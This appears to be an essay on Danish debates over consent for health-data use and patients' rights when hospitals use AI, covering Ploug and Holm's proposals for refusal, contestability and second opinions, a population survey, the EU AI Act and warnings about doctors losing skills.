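In *Medicinsk data og etik* (2017), the written version of his talk, Kappel distinguished between privacy and freedom. He argued that a neighbour who hides a camera in someone's shower intrudes on that person's private life, but a hospital that includes a blood sample in an analysis of thousands does not, because nobody is interested in the individual. He thought the main danger was that companies and authorities could use such data to interfere in people's lives as they please. The law should therefore limit what they may do, he argued,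 and public bodies should check that they comply.

Kappel argued that consent does little to prevent such interference. Suppose a company studies people who have told it they suffer from stress, discovers that they click around Facebook in a particular impatient way, and sells this pattern to advertisers. A stressed person who refused to take part will still get the advertisements aimed at stressed people, because enough others gave the company their data. Kappel also argued that people usually consent because they trust an institution, not because they have read its information, so it is more useful to make sure that the institution behaves properly. He pointed out that the road authority and Statistics Denmark collect data about people without consent, and that nobody would think of requiring it.

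Ploug accepted part of this. In his slides for the day, *Wearables & informeret samtykke*, he reported that 67 to 85 per cent of people agree to online terms or privacy policies after reading little or none of them. He listed data supervision, the EU's data protection regulation and a culture of security as other safeguards. But he defended consent as a way for people to take a position on the purpose, funding and methods of data use, and to protect themselves against social pressure.

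Kappel has the better argument on protection from harm, and his stress example shows the same weakness in consent as the circumcision register. But he would let a democratic process decide which uses are acceptable, and that process may not protect a minority when three quarters of the population want to ban its custom. A right to refuse would at least let members of the minority withhold their own data from research they consider hostile.

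### What the law did

Danish law has stayed closer to Kappel's position than to Ploug's. The EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, lets countries make exceptions for research. Ploug and Holm had predicted in 2017 that Denmark would use such exceptions to keep allowing research without consent. When parliament next relaxed the rules, research that used only data still required no consent.

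That amendment came into force on 1 January 2024. According to the law firm Plesner's *New Rules On Health Research And Health Data Research Projects* (2024), ethics committees can now allow certain clinical studies without participants' informed consent. The studies must compare equivalent standard treatments that Danish hospital departments already use, and participants must not undergo any other trial procedures. The legal term is "low-risk clinical studies", although the treatments need not be low-risk. A patient could therefore receive one of two accepted drugs as part of a comparison without agreeing to take part.

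The amendment also gave committees more flexibility to approve exploratory research, in which researchers search large amounts of data for new hypotheses. Access to the data must be limited, and the patients' rights, integrity and privacy need special consideration. Committees thus had a role in some research that used only data, in line with what all 17 Council members had wanted for genetic data in 2015. The members had disagreed about consent, and the law moved further from the majority's position on it.

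The government's plans for patient choice did not follow the meta consent model either. The government started the chapter on choice in its 2018 plan from the fact that people have different attitudes to the use of their data, much as Ploug and Holm did. But it proposed better ways to block access to records, and consent in special cases, such as using data to look for early signs of illness in frail older people. For research on tissue, it pointed to the existing opt-out register. The chapter mentions neither meta consent nor the Council. The Danish Health Data Authority traced its 2023 plan to the government's digital health strategy for 2018–2022. The similar aims are therefore not evidence that Ploug influenced either plan.

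## Advice on AI in the health service since 2018

Medical AI systems are trained on thousands of earlier cases, using the kinds of records, scans and samples that Danes had been arguing about since 2014, and then suggest a diagnosis or treatment for a new patient. Ploug still asked what say people should have over the use of their data, but from 2018 he also asked what say they should have when a hospital uses AI to diagnose or treat them.

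### Expert advice in 2018 and 2019

Ida Auken, a member of parliament, and Thomas Damkjær Petersen, president of the engineers' association IDA, set up the SIRI commission in 2016 as a think tank on AI in Danish society. Ploug was one of six members of its expert group on AI and ethics, which also included a computer scientist and a representative of the psychologists' association. Pernille Tranberg and Gry Hasselbalch of the think tank DataEthics.eu wrote the commission's 2018 ethics report, so it is not evidence of Ploug's own view on any particular point.

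The report describes three possible futures for health care. In one, a general practitioner predicts illness from a patient's DNA, step counts, phone location and social media. The commission feared that this would mostly help educated people who are comfortable with technology, and that insurers might get hold of the data. In another, AI helps to find a woman's breast cancer on a scan, and a robot assists the surgeon. In the third, parents agree to a chip in their son's brain that monitors him for cancer, and have a GPS tracker added so that they can find him. The story ends after his death, when his widow brings him back as a cloned android.

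The SIRI commission recommended that AI should complement people and never replace them, and that people should always have the final say and always know whether they are talking to a machine. It also wanted a standard way of explaining algorithms, work to reduce bias in data, compulsory assessments of ethical and social effects, and independent audits. In the breast cancer story, it asked whether patients should always have access to a human, or to a human second opinion, but made no recommendation on either.

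The Danish Council on Ethics also named Ploug among the outside experts in its 2019 report on health wearables. At the Council's 2017 debate day on the subject, Ploug had pointed out that an attractive offer can make people underestimate the risks and decide too quickly. He also argued that consent lets people protect themselves against unwanted changes in society, such as less solidarity. He returned to both ideas in his work on AI.

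### A right to refuse

In 2020 Ploug and Holm proposed that patients should be able to refuse to have AI diagnose them or plan their treatment. As they explained in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), this would not let patients demand that a hospital avoid all equipment containing AI.

One of their three grounds was the doctor's role in helping patients form preferences and act on them. A woman with breast cancer may discover how much treatment she is willing to go through only by talking it over with someone who understands her situation. If a system produces a treatment plan directly from the scan, that conversation may come too late or not at all.

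They also pointed to bias and opacity. An algorithm widely used in health care selected too few black patients for extra care, and correcting it would have raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Such errors are hard to notice in a single case because nobody can follow step by step how the system reaches its result.

The remaining ground for refusal was reasonable worry about AI's long-term effects on society. Ploug and Holm treated the patient as a citizen who may act on a political view if it meets certain standards of rationality. This seems the weakest of the three grounds, because one patient's refusal will hardly change how hospitals use AI, and somebody would have to judge whether the patient's worry was reasonable enough.

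Refusal can also be bad for the patient. If the system finds tumours that doctors miss, a woman who refuses it is more likely to have a cancer missed. Other patients may also lose out, since a radiologist who reads her scan unaided has less time for theirs. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, an article about clinicians' use of language models, advises clinicians to respect a refusal where this is safe and feasible, but accepts that a hospital need not run a complete parallel service without AI.

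Ploug and Holm conceded much of this. They wrote that patients who refuse AI give up its benefits and do nothing to correct the error or bias that worried them. Patients will also find it harder to refuse as the systems improve, much as people click through terms and conditions because they want the service. They proposed adding other rights that let patients question the AI while still benefiting from it.

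### What a patient could challenge

EU data protection law gives people some right to contest automated decisions about them. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm argued that patients can use this right only if they get enough information. They listed 13 pieces of information under four headings.

The table shows what a woman could challenge if an AI system reported a probable cancer from her breast scan and a radiologist agreed.

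| What she can challenge | What the hospital must be able to tell her | A question she might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | The types of data and where they came from | Did the system use an old note in my record that is wrong? |
| Bias | What data the system learned from, who labelled them, and what tests for bias it has been through | Did it learn from enough women like me? |
| Performance | How accurate it is and how anyone knows, the main signs behind the diagnosis, the alternatives, and what would lead to a new assessment | How often does it mistake a harmless lump for cancer? |
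| Division of labour | What the AI did, what the staff did, and who is legally responsible | Did the radiologist look at the scan before seeing the system's answer? |

Her first question could settle the matter, because if the system relied on a note about cancer that was actually her sister's, the hospital can correct the record and run the analysis again. Bias is harder to deal with, because even if she learns that the training data included few women like her, she still won't know whether her own result is wrong. Ploug and Holm suggested that the hospital could then change some of the input and see whether the diagnosis changes. That is straightforward if the system uses a recorded age or ethnicity, but much harder if it uses only an image.

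They did not expect most patients to want any of this. A hospital would have to tell every patient that AI had provided advice and that staff had used it. The rest must be available on request, which would require developers to document their systems and hospitals to train staff to explain them.

Ploug and Holm argued that contestability costs money but does not reduce accuracy, because it does not require anyone to follow every calculation. This is convincing for most of the 13 items, which a hospital can keep on file, but less so for the main signs behind a diagnosis. Software can highlight the part of a scan that influenced the result, but the woman still does not learn why that part looked like cancer. Ploug and Holm themselves later argued, in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), that current ideas of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

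### A second opinion, possibly from another machine

An explanation may leave the woman as worried as before. Ploug and Holm therefore argued that the health service should have a duty to arrange a second opinion when it uses AI.

They had to explain why AI is a special case, since doctors make mistakes too. A doctor can give reasons, adapt them to the patient and think again, although people tend to look for evidence that they were right the first time. A fixed model that gets the same scan again will give the same answer. Doctors who work with such systems also tend to rely on them too much, especially under time pressure, a problem researchers call automation bias. Over time they may lose skills and so rely on the system even more.

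Ploug and Holm thought the second opinion could come from another AI system instead of a doctor, as long as the two systems were substantially independent. They also argued that patients should have the right to choose a decision made by AI alone if it is likely to give a better result than one involving a doctor, even if no doctor can explain it. This is hard to reconcile with the SIRI commission's recommendation that people should always have the final say.

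It may be difficult to ensure that the two AI systems are independent, because two companies could train their systems on the same collections of scans, and the systems could then make the same mistakes. If the systems disagree, somebody must still decide whether the woman needs an operation. The best argument for an AI second opinion is probably speed, since patients can currently get a second opinion only when treatment can wait, and automation bias is most likely in urgent cases.

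### What Danes wanted from AI

For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Anna Sundby, Thomas Moeslund and Holm asked Danes to choose between imaginary AI systems. They picked six features that might matter to people, based on earlier research and two focus groups held in September 2019. They invited 1,678 members of a Gallup panel, selected to match the adult population, and 1,027 completed the survey.

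Each respondent saw 12 sets of three systems and chose from each set the one they would prefer for their own diagnosis or treatment, or none. The systems differed in several ways at once, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature influenced the choices.

| Feature | Share of total weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Whether a doctor or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8 |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3 |
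| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8 |
| How accurate it is compared with a doctor | 6.6 |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0 |
| How severe the disease is | 1.5 |

The average respondent would give up quite a lot of accuracy for an explanation. On the survey's preference scale, a system lost 1.38 points if its decisions were harder to explain than a doctor's rather than equally easy. It gained only 0.59 points if it was significantly better than a doctor rather than equally good.

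However, no system in the survey was worse than a doctor. The low weight for accuracy therefore means that people cared little about improvements beyond a doctor's level, not that they would accept a bad system. Ploug and colleagues acknowledged that including worse systems would probably have changed the result. They left such systems out because they did not expect hospitals to adopt them.

People also seem to answer differently when researchers ask them to choose directly between accuracy and explainability. The review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a British citizens' jury study by van der Veer and colleagues in which 86 to 92 per cent preferred the more accurate system in health care. The Danish survey is thus a good reason to want explanations from systems that already match doctors, but not to reject a much more accurate system that cannot provide them.

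The wish for a responsible doctor was much stronger. It is in tension with a right to choose AI alone, though such a right would not force anyone to use it. About 84 per cent of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the health care system, but trust was not significantly linked to how much importance they gave to explanations or to a doctor's responsibility. Similarly, in the earlier survey, Danes who trusted health staff still wanted control over their data. Ploug and colleagues concluded that respondents did not particularly fear AI. This conclusion holds for accidental harm, which about a quarter expected to some or a large extent, but almost three quarters expected more data collection and mass surveillance.

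### The case against the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, treats medical AI as high-risk, and puts most duties on the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them.

Ploug was lead author on a commentary on the Act in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in June 2025. According to the press release, *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* (2025), the commentary criticised the Act for neglecting patients' individual preferences, the systemic and long-term effects of AI, and patients' lack of influence on regulation. Ploug said that patients have different values regarding accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care. In breast screening, for example, one woman might accept several false alarms to avoid a missed cancer while another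 might dread the false alarms more, and approving a system as safe enough does not settle whose preference it should follow.

The commentary called for patients to have rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion. It also said they should be able to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent, which might cover a program that searches people's social media posts for signs of depression. The commentary again included consent, although Ploug and Holm had argued in 2023 that it protects patients less effectively than a second opinion. In slides for a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) likewise listed a right to care by humans only, but treated the right to know that AI has been involved as part of the minimum.

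Even that minimum is legally uncertain. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making* points out that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right to refuse automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether doctors must tell patients that they used AI.

The commentary is therefore right that patients lack clear rights. But rights depend largely on patients to exercise them, and someone who has just learned that she may have cancer is badly placed to investigate a training set. Kappel made a similar point about consent in 2017, arguing that making institutions behave properly matters more. Testing a system before hospitals use it also protects patients who never ask a question. Ploug and Holm themselves wrote that individual rights should supplement risk-based rules, which is easier to accept than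 replacing those rules with rights.

### Bill L 182 and the Council's warning

In 2025 the Danish parliament considered bill L 182, which provided for national rules on using health data for purposes other than research and statistics. Those purposes included developing new AI and decision support, where a system helps staff choose a diagnosis or treatment. Kirsten Normann Andersen, a member of parliament for the Socialist People's Party, asked whether the government would involve the Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), which is separate from the Danish Council on Ethics. Two government documents from November 2024, on health reform and the life sciences, had envisaged a role for the Data Ethics Council in work on digital solutions.

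In *L 182*, the health minister, Sophie Løhde (2025), saw no need for further safeguards. She answered on 12 May that data protection law already requires measures such as pseudonymising data and using no more of it than necessary, and that the ministry would write the new rules in close cooperation with the Data Protection Agency. She did not mention consent or a right to refuse, but the question had not asked about them. Her priorities were much like those of her predecessor Hækkerup ten years earlier.

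Contestability would do little to help the people whose data such a bill concerns. The woman with the breast scan could challenge how the system used her data in her own diagnosis, but a patient whose old scans helped train the system has no diagnosis to challenge. That patient would need the kind of say over their data that meta consent was meant to provide.

Christine Nellemann, who chairs the Danish Council on Ethics, was more concerned about what AI does to doctors. In *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens*, published in the newspaper B.T. on 21 November, Christensen (2026) reported her warning that doctors may lose skills as hospitals use more AI, and that patients could suffer as a result. Nellemann compared this to calculators making people worse at mental arithmetic. The article presents the warning as the Council's fear, but she is the only member it quotes. Neither the article nor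 Løhde's answer mentions Ploug.

Christensen also described a Polish study of bowel examinations at four centres before and after they began using AI regularly. The share of examinations in which doctors found early signs of bowel cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers saw this as a possible sign of lost skills but could not establish that AI was the cause, since other things may have changed in that time. The study is still more direct evidence than Ploug and Holm had in 2023, when they relied partly on a study of family doctors who felt that electronic records had weakened their clinical knowledge.

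Nellemann's remedy was for doctors to know their profession thoroughly, so that they can take over when the technology fails. A second opinion from another AI system would not keep them in practice. The right to refuse AI depends even more on doctors' skills, because a woman who refuses it needs a radiologist who can still read her scan well without it.
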